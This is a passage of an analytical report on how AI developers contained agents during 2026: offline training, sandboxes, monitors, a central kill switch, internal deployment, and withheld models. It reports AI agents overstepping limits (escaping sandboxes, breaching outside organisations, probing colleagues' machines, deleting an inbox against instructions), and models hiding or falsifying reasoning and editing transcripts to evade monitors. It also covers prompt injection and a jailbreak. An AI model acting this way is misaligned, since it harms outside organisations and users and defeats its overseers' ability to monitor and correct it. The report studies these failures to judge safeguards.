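OpenAI seems to have found many of its cases after the fact. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the company is reviewing its models' past activity and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. (California's lawsuit against OpenAI counts 80 incidents.) These numbers don't give a failure rate, because one incident can affect several organisations and OpenAI has not said how many runs stayed within their limits. But they do count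 against its earlier supervision, because the company would have had far fewer organisations to notify if it had been watching its models' internet connections closely at the time.

In the Hugging Face, September and Anthropic cases, developers wanted isolation for at least some tests but implemented it badly. The months of attacks during ordinary training tasks better support Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that developers will not contain their systems. OpenAI had apparently chosen a live connection for those tasks, which it later said did not need one.

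### The August rules and the argument over connected tests

On 18 August OpenAI announced general requirements for its research environments. Jobs that run model-written or otherwise untrusted code now need a stronger sandbox, as does software that a model's output could compromise. The requirements also cover the network, where OpenAI designed its new controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. The engineers now assume that any single barrier may fail, which they evidently did not assume in July.

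OpenAI said it had "started implementing" the rules, which were still selective. The network controls applied to higher-risk and untrusted jobs, and OpenAI kept the strictest level for Astra, models built for cyber work and other cyber-related jobs. A significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, whom it describes as OpenAI's head of research, as saying the company was committed to higher standards even when they affected its pace.

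Business Standard reports that OpenAI reduced the number of routes by which models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. These services measure how a run is going, record what happened and check who has permission to do what. The machines running the models used these services, but the models themselves were not supposed to.

By then, people were publicly disagreeing about whether a test environment should have any such connection. Pilling and Keirstead thought hacking tests should have no ordinary route to the internet, while OpenAI's anonymous security engineer complained about people who kept asking why the company could not simply unplug its models. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* explains the engineer's position more fully, saying that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but still tractable.

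Part of the disagreement comes from treating all connections alike. If a test needs outside software, staff can fetch it and put it where the agents can only read it, as Keirstead suggested. Logs and measurements are more difficult because they have to leave the environment for researchers to read them elsewhere. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may use a logging service with internet access only if the customer trusts that service. OpenAI was the customer here, and it had to find out whether its services deserved that trust.

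The case for a live connection is strongest for browsing agents, because an agent that will work on the real web should arguably be tested there. A fake web may also distort the results. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* warns of "eval awareness", in which a model suspects it is being tested and does things it might not otherwise do. If an agent behaves well only in environments that look artificial, testing it only in those environments will make it seem safer than it is.

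The strength of this argument depends on the test. A few supervised trials on the live web seem defensible for a browsing assistant with its safety training intact, especially since customers will soon use it there. The argument is weak for a hacking test with the guardrails removed, because the tester can build the targets, and if something goes wrong, the people harmed are outsiders who never agreed to take part.

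### From the September pause to offline training

OpenAI announced its move to offline training in October, but it had made some of the change earlier. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company says the model in the September case got outside its "offline world". So the substitute for the web already existed by 20 September, at least for that run, and the incident was a failure of the new arrangement. That is more worrying than a failure of the old one would have been. It happened after two months of security work, while the company was looking for this kind of fault.

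The August slowdown had mostly ended by then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

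During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as in aviation would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

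OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October under a new arrangement, which it did not explain publicly until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI's own red-teaming still found weaknesses, including in almost every service that it had left with limited internet access. The company says it has fixed them, tightened its network limits and reserved computing power to continue red-teaming. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on the same day that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

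These results are less damning than they may look, because a developer that attacks its own barriers with its strongest models should expect to find weaknesses, and it is better placed than one that has never tried. OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding the activity from its monitors. This statement does not rule out a route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice only after the model had used it.

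On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop a run quickly (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a human or automated decision to stop the job. The system does not depend on the code of individual research jobs, which OpenAI considers too scattered and changeable to carry critical protections.

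The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. In August OpenAI allowed up to 30 minutes for an alert to go out and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm. The Insider reports that the monitoring model can now trigger a stop itself, which would remove the wait for staff in the cases it recognises. An attack that went on for days, like the one on Hugging Face, would give such a system plenty of time to act. The system would help little against a model that needed only a few seconds of access, or against behaviour the monitor did not recognise.

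OpenAI set its software to reject every request from frontier research if Control Room goes down, and planned to extend this to the rest of its research within days. A fault in one safety system can therefore halt the company's most valuable work. Managers who cared only about speed would probably have let requests through during an outage.

### What the offline rule covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three layers of isolation for research. Sandboxes restrict what the model can do. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones, separate the job from the physical machine. Network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These barriers seem to go further than the arrangement Clubic described in October, which limited only the models to the offline copy. Staff must still have some way to operate the cluster from elsewhere,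 so it is not air-gapped.

Inside these barriers, the models practise searching, browsing and using applications on stored web pages. The rule applies to frontier models in training and, according to Engadget, to most evaluation. The company has not said how much evaluation is exempt, so the exceptions could include some of the most dangerous tests or only a few harmless ones, such as checking whether an agent can book a table.

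OpenAI's rule applies only to models in the research stage. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each transition. IT之家 reports that once a model is in internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and system-level controls at this point. It is strictest during research because a model at that stage may not have completed its safety training.

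That reasoning is sensible, but it makes isolation depend on a judgement about the model's goals, and containment is useful mainly because it should hold even when that judgement is wrong. A model might behave well throughout research because it can tell that it is being evaluated. It would then pass the review and get a live connection, with nothing like the training perimeter to limit what it could reach. A finished model is also usually more capable than the same model halfway through training. OpenAI's order of strictness therefore makes sense if its alignment tests work. If they don't, the models with the most access will be the capable ones whose faults the tests missed. The review is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the staff's conclusions, not that it must.

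OpenAI has not said exactly when it would end the rule, but it justifies offline training by the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. It can work on the first two, but it has much less influence over how well the rest of the world secures its servers. If OpenAI treats infrastructure security as a real condition, the rule could last for years. If it doesn't, progress on monitoring alone might be enough for it to allow internet access during training again.

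A second commitment could outlast the rule. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as saying that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access" to the live internet by a frontier model. This would still allow access that OpenAI has authorised, so a future training run could have a list of approved websites, or even a fairly open connection. OpenAI could keep this commitment and still return to something like the practice of early 2026, with better access controls.

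### Anthropic, Google and the other developers

Anthropic acted first in October. Press accounts differ on how far it went. Сизов reports that it limited live internet access for its newest models, but the 9 October TechCrunch headline he links to mentions only cutting off internal evaluations from the internet, as did Clubic. Most likely, Anthropic restricted the tests it runs on its newest models, and these accounts do not establish a rule for all its training. That would make sense, since its known breaches happened during evaluations.

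If this is right, OpenAI's policy covers frontier training but leaves an exception for some evaluation, while Anthropic's covers evaluation but may leave training unchanged. Saying that both companies have taken their models offline would therefore overstate what each has done.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that, according to Anthropic, the decision was independent of any security incident. The delay would not count as containment in any case, because it postponed new models without limiting what existing ones could access.

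Google's Chrome team has built a version of the offline approach for auto browse, a feature that lets an agent use websites on a person's behalf. The team tests the feature on thousands of simulated sites. When the agent goes to a familiar web address, it gets a generated imitation of the site. Other agents build these imitations. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and critics look for faults and send the work back. A person decides which kinds of task the sites should support. Unlike OpenAI's offline world, which relies heavily on stored pages, Google's sites are synthetic and let an agent fill in a form or go through a checkout.

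The Chrome team tests agents on simulated websites only partly for safety. It said that letting agents loose on the public web during tests would be irresponsible. But the web also changes all the time, so a developer can't tell whether an agent has improved or a website has become easier. With simulated sites, every test starts from the same point. The team can also plant hostile instructions anywhere on a page to see whether the agent obeys them, which would be hard to do on other people's websites.

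These advantages weaken the claim that isolation has only drawbacks. They also make Google's system poor evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, since a company with no fear of its agents would still build it to get better measurements. The system also doesn't show how Google trains its Gemini models, because it is one team's method for testing a browser feature.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions do not bind Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Even OpenAI, which presumably follows its rivals closely, says it does not know whether their standards are comparable to its own. A laboratory with no public policy could have excellent sandboxes, or it could still be training agents on the live web while its competitors pay to isolate theirs. The second possibility matters more for the race argument, because one such developer is enough for that argument to hold.

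### How the attempts rate

OpenAI has published enough for a comparison between its practice before the break-in and its practice in late November 2026.

| Step on the scale | Before mid-July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Isolate certain tests | Keep all frontier training and most evaluation offline |
| Written rule | Safeguards during development for Critical models | No live internet in frontier training; an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents |
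| Implementation | Sandboxes for some jobs, internet tools for others | Sandboxes, virtual machines and a network barrier around the cluster |
| Testing | Missed the fault behind the July break-in | Continuing attacks by OpenAI's models; vulnerabilities reported by METR and Redwood |
| Persistence | Unknown | About seven weeks from the restart to the November post |

The written rule has improved the most. In September OpenAI wrote that safety documentation *should* be a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning. By November, Raj reports, every research job involving agents had to have an approved safety case. Employees can now violate a firm requirement, although a weak safety case would satisfy it if the approvers are lenient.

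Testing has improved too, but it still depends heavily on the company itself. ITPro lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will get deep access to OpenAI's models and systems. The assignments it describes concern alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models, and none is specifically to try to break the isolation. The work by METR and Redwood in October suggests that outsiders can do this effectively, and an independent test every few months would be more useful than another description of the barriers.

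Under the earlier rule for accidental connections, a second accident lowers a laboratory's grade only if the laboratory added no new check after the first. OpenAI added many checks between July and September, and one of them apparently caught the fault, so its second failure does not lower its grade. Anthropic's grade is less certain. Its breaches went back to April and involved several models. Unless it added checks between them, its grade for that period should be lower than OpenAI's for the autumn. Its October limits are a real attempt at isolation, though on the available accounts a smaller one than OpenAI's.

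Any favourable verdict on OpenAI is still weakest on whether the company will persist. It has twice stopped valuable work, for two weeks and then for 11 days, and the offline rule was still in force on 18 November. But seven weeks is too short for a rival to train a better agent on the live web and win customers with it. The rule may also become easier to keep. OpenAI has already paid to build its offline world, and if the models trained there browse as well as their predecessors, it will have little reason to return to the live web. The isolation would then protect outsiders just as well, but it would no longer show that a developer will accept a lasting disadvantage for containment.

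## Access given to AI agents inside companies and in products

OpenAI's offline rule no longer applies after research, and employees then connect the model to the systems they use for work. If OpenAI sells the model, customers likewise connect it to their own mail, files and machines. A model that learned to browse on stored copies of web pages now acts on real ones. For example, ETV Bharat mentions Dots, agents that browse the web and run apps.

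### Agents at work inside the developer

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal code a hundredfold in six months, so that share can't have started above 1%.

It is less clear how much this speeds up research. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports a November finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Business Standard gives a weaker version, that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI assistance.

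These figures measure how much work agents do, not what permissions they hold. A company could get most of its code from a model that only drafts changes for engineers to read and apply. OpenAI lets staff give a model much broader access, including to Slack and the open internet. IT之家 reports that the safeguards at this stage are meant to stop a model from bypassing security limits, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. This is harder than blocking network access, because the safeguards have to pick out forbidden messages from the many permitted ones on the same connection.

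Transformer also describes a danger that no network limit would remove. A model that writes the code for experiments could alter some numbers or steer researchers towards a dead end. To use the code, the company has to take it out of the sandbox, along with any flaws. Reviewers have to catch those flaws, and they have more to read as agents do a larger share of the work.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

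The most detailed public account of internal use is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It concerns an unreleased model that can work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. In May, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company gave some employees monitored access to the model, then paused that access after seeing failures that its earlier evaluations had missed.

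One failure began with conflicting instructions. During an internal evaluation, the model improved on the best method in a public contest for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around a sandbox that should have blocked it. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, but this one kept trying for about an hour.

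OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked method was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back, and it could not have taken back a more sensitive secret either.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. This is a form of containment, but it relies on the judgment of a user who may be keen to get the result.

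To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a few of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored the same employee's other machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines. Ordinary permissions presumably stopped it. If so, the case is a good argument for having fixed limits as well as a monitor.

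OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had also been adjusting the monitor, whose first version was deliberately conservative, to interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this does not weaken the safeguards. That may be true, since people learn to click past constant false alarms. But repeated small adjustments of this kind could also erode a limit.

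### Were the safeguards switched on?

Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on 29 September that models inside laboratories have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan and his colleague Sam Manning meant this had happened many times. Chan thought it might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name one. He and Manning had just published a paper with senior people at the companies they were criticising, OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

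The companies' statements support part of the charge. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that when its models breached three organisations, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) used in its public versions. But we can learn little from tests of hacking ability about an agent doing routine work, such as fixing code for an engineer.

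The order in which OpenAI extended its monitoring is better evidence about everyday use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company extended monitoring from high-risk internal deployments and frontier training to more activity involving tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by October it was monitoring internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In November OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. These extensions imply that its coverage was incomplete in the summer. Chan's remark therefore seems fair for OpenAI in the first half of 2026 but rather out of date by November, at least on monitoring.

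METR studied internal use of AI models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that spring. According to Wiblin (2026), it concluded that models at all four companies could start small unauthorised operations of their own but were still too error-prone to do meaningful damage.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether this has changed. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme OpenAI announced in mid-November is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the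 approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, an employee can give an agent access to Slack messages that the people assessing the company's safety may not see.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out the steps that Anthropic, which he runs, was taking on its own. News reports focused on two of them, a delay in training the company's next model and a waiting period before new models help build their successors.

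Anthropic is delaying the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along. The delay affects only the pace of development, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes that smaller research projects are continuing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The post accepts that the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

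After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may still use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

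As described, the wait restricts which projects the new model may work on. It could also limit the model's reach if engineers removed its access to the code and data for its successor, but the exempt projects may need the same code and computers. Staff also have to decide whether work such as a better method for training models to follow instructions counts as safety or capability research. The rule therefore mostly limits pace, and only slightly, because Anthropic can continue capability research with its previous model and loses only the difference between the two models for two weeks. The delay also gives researchers time to find a serious fault before the new model works on its successor, which may be its main benefit.

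Two less prominent steps come closer to containment. Reuters reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and IANS reports that it limited internal use of a model while testing continued. These reports probably describe the same decision. While the limit lasts, the model can reach less of the company, whatever its goals are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Their stated purpose is to make it harder for hackers to steal weights, so they are primarily a form of access restriction, though they might also make it harder for a model to get out.

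### From browsing to the whole computer

The ChatGPT plugins of March 2023 gave a model a read-only browser and access to services that other companies had chosen to connect. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let Claude look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. Claude could then use programs designed for people, without anyone building a connection for each one. In 2025 coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex began running commands on programmers' own machines. An agent that can run commands can usually also read the files there and install software, unless somebody prevents it.

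Some assistants combine these abilities with access to a person's private mail and files. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, is an extreme but popular example. Users install the open-source software on a personal computer and connect it to a model of their choice. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that established assistants such as Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do many of the same things, but that OpenClaw is designed to act on its own initiative and is most useful with complete access.

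| What OpenClaw can touch | What it can do there |
|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Manage both, including deleting messages |
| The computer | Run programs and tools, and use files |
| The web browser | Look up information and use online services |
| Chat apps such as Signal, Teams and WhatsApp | Read past conversations and attachments, and send messages |
| Stored passwords and access keys | Log in to the user's other services |

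In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Like refusal training, her instruction depended on the model following it. If her mail account had blocked the assistant from deleting anything, her messages would have been safe even after the model ignored or forgot the instruction.

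Yue's assistant was trying to do what she wanted, but an outsider can also influence an assistant by hiding instructions in something it reads. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant that can read and send mail has all three, since the inbox is private and anyone can write to it. Removing any one of the three stops an outsider from stealing data this way. An assistant that can draft replies but not send them is less convenient, but a hidden instruction can't make it send the user's documents to a stranger unless it has another way to communicate externally.

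James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw without any such limits. He would use it only inside a virtual machine, on an isolated network with strict traffic rules. He suspects that many people just run it on their laptops. He gives no count, but a quick search by Jamieson O'Reilly, another security specialist, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. In one attack, criminals tampered with a different coding assistant so that it installed OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it.

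### How much sandboxing is left to the customer

Businesses that build agents on a commercial model have better tools than Yue had. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run, using public documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. Three of the mechanisms limit what an agent can do. For each of these three, the paper considers 12 types of human adversary, who differ in skill and in whether they develop, deploy, use or modify the model.

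| Mechanism | Vendors offering it (of the three examined in detail) | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that permit or block an agent's actions | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Authorising and sandboxing the use of tools | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Switching off a running deployment | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

All three vendors therefore sell some form of sandboxing. Ansari rates it as deployable, meaning that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. The rating does not measure how many customers use it or whether they set it up well. He also finds that his mechanisms are ready only if the deployer, usually the business that builds a product on the model, cooperates. Even an excellent sandbox gives little protection to a customer who gives the agent an administrator's password and runs its commands outside the sandbox.

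These ratings come mainly from one person. A second rater checked readiness for seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The adversaries are also all human, so "adequate" does not mean that a sandbox would hold against a capable model trying to escape. The ratings cover commercial providers, and Ansari treats software on consumers' own machines, where OpenClaw runs, as a gap in coverage.

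Letting customers decide what an agent can access has an advantage, because a hospital knows better than a model developer which of its databases the agent needs. But customers know much less than the developer about how the model fails. A vendor could make the strict setting the default and require a deliberate choice to loosen it. The hospital could still give an agent access to one database, and a small firm that never looked at the settings would have some protection.

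### Can layers replace isolation?

OpenAI responds to the worry about access with defence in depth, using several safeguards so that if one fails, others still help. Once a model leaves the training perimeter, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls, because a working agent needs access to whatever it works on.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If they tend to miss the same actions, close to one in ten could get through, and the second and third safeguards would add very little.

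There is reason to expect that alignment and monitoring will sometimes fail together. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and the company acknowledges that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. A fault in training that gives a model bad aims might also teach it to omit them from its reasoning. This worry is plausible given that Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts. A limit on network access or file permissions does not depend on the model's honesty, so it is a useful addition to the other layers.

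OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring works. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had originally breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the safeguards after studying this incident, so the September case, which was new, is a fairer test. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later.

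Both results come from research environments, where any contact with the live internet is suspicious. In internal deployment, an agent may have permission to use the internet, so a monitor has to recognise which connection serves a bad purpose. The monitor will probably be slower or raise more false alarms, and OpenAI's effort to reduce interruptions for the long-running model suggests that false alarms were already a nuisance. In products, even a quick alert can come too late, since Yue's assistant did not need a 30-hour head start to empty an inbox.

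OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. That is a good reason to add monitoring to a sandbox, but a much weaker reason to remove the sandbox once monitoring is in place. The layered approach seems defensible for ordinary work that people can undo, such as a change to code with a saved earlier version. For access that an agent rarely needs, or actions that nobody can reverse, a narrow permission causes little inconvenience and protects against failures that the other layers share.

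### How far internal use and products get on the scale

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they intend to limit some models in internal use, and have done so at least once. The written rules for internal use are less precise than those for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces a rule from OpenAI's framework that a model with High cyber capability, one level below Critical, needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. An employee could comply by improving the model's training or monitoring, without restricting what the model can access. Because the rule covers only large-scale deployment, it could also still allow a small trial like the one that went wrong.

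OpenAI has implemented much of this. It monitors all internal use of tools, and at least one of its monitors can pause a session. But most of these safeguards respond to what an agent does with broad access instead of limiting that access, so implementation is weaker for internal use than for training. METR's study and OpenAI's replays have brought testing further along than one might expect, although the limits on the new assessors could slow it. On persistence, OpenAI withdrew a capable model from its own staff despite the inconvenience, but restored limited access before outsiders had heard of the problem. Anthropic's restriction on one model is too recent to judge.

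Containment is weaker in products than inside companies. Vendors have built permission rules and sandboxes, but customers can largely choose whether to use them, and no vendor's rules bind someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back whole models from general release, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. This delays public access to those models but does not limit what assistants already on sale can access. Anthropic meanwhile released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In their November announcements, neither company committed to holding back a popular connection that a competitor sells, such as one that lets an assistant send email without asking.

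## Limits on who may use or copy a model

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept some models from the public in 2026. Withholding a model restricts who can use it but doesn't reduce its abilities. Inside the company, the model usually has its tools as well, so it can damage whatever its developer has connected it to.

The break-in at Hugging Face involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, while the other was more powerful and not available to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Withholding the stronger model from the public did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running it.

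### What withholding protects against

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be sold safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. One idea under discussion is to keep frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders only narrower products, such as ones for science or business. Some employees want to stop training new models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced that it will withhold its whole next generation of models.

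An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

This seems right about accidents and loss of control. According to Mills, some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Such a model first endangers the company that runs it. If only employees may use the model, fewer outsiders can discover the fault.

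Withholding a model does help against misuse. A criminal without an account can't ask it to break into a bank, and a hobbyist can't connect it to OpenClaw and give it their passwords. If nobody has stolen a copy, the developer can also switch off every running instance.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a newspaper article cited by the Center for AI Safety that it seems dangerous to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. Keeping models internal would leave the strongest AI with a handful of companies, which is a drawback even if they all behave well.

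### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and said it was too good at hacking to release immediately, according to CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic's latest Claude AI model*. Blaze Media's *Anthropic says its own new model is too dangerous for the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the preview version to 40 selected companies under Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic reportedly promised up to $100 million in free use.

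Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix weaknesses before the wider public got the model. Logan Graham, who leads its vulnerability testing, said Mythos had found flaws that security researchers and automated tools had missed for decades, and had worked out how to exploit some of them.

Such a head start helps only if the repairs reach the people who need them. When one of the 40 companies fixes a flaw in its software, every customer still has to install the update, and a small hospital may take months. The programme also required Anthropic to trust the staff of 40 organisations with the ability it was keeping from everyone else.

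OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019, saying its GPT-2 model was too risky to release because people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. It later published the model in full, and GPT-2 now looks weak by current standards. Sceptics can fairly cite this when a company calls its own product too dangerous to sell. The comparison is weaker for Mythos, though, because software makers can check whether a reported flaw exists.

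### Why Fable 5 went offline three days after launch

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which CNA describes as the same basic model as Mythos with added safeguards against its use for hacking. The safeguards classified each request before the model received it and redirected unsafe ones to a less powerful model. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic had to act because a US government export control directive barred anyone who is not a US national from using the models. It seems to have cut off American users too, presumably because it could not reliably check nationality. The government did not publicly explain the directive at the time. Anthropic said it believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and feared that people could use it to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The research behind the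 directive appeared to come from engineers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, competes with it and belonged to Project Glasswing.

Within two days of the launch, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had also published what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions that help determine how a model behaves. It is unclear how much this would help an attacker.

Project Glasswing and Fable 5 restricted the same abilities in different ways. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was open to the public and relied on a program to recognise dangerous requests, so anyone who fooled that program could reach the full model. Anthropic says that no current provider can achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer that sells a model with dangerous abilities to the public has to accept that some people will gain access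 to them. Selling only to vetted customers is safer but brings in far less money.

A government imposed the suspension, so it is poor evidence about what developers do voluntarily. It does show how quickly a company can withdraw a model when no one else has the weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by 9 November, so the directive did not keep this line of models off the market for long.

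### Astra's cyber functions and the shelving of GPT-6.1

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the model anyway, in two versions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. It also said it planned to widen access to the cyber functions and make the safeguards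 less restrictive through a programme called Daybreak.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was instead worried about the model's own behaviour. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Exame reported that OpenAI later confirmed the delay and said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria.

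A model that exceeds its authorised scope is at least as worrying inside the developer as outside, since employees may connect it to the company's code and internal messages. Shelving the release spared customers this risk, but making OpenAI's own systems safer would have required a separate decision to restrict the model's internal use.

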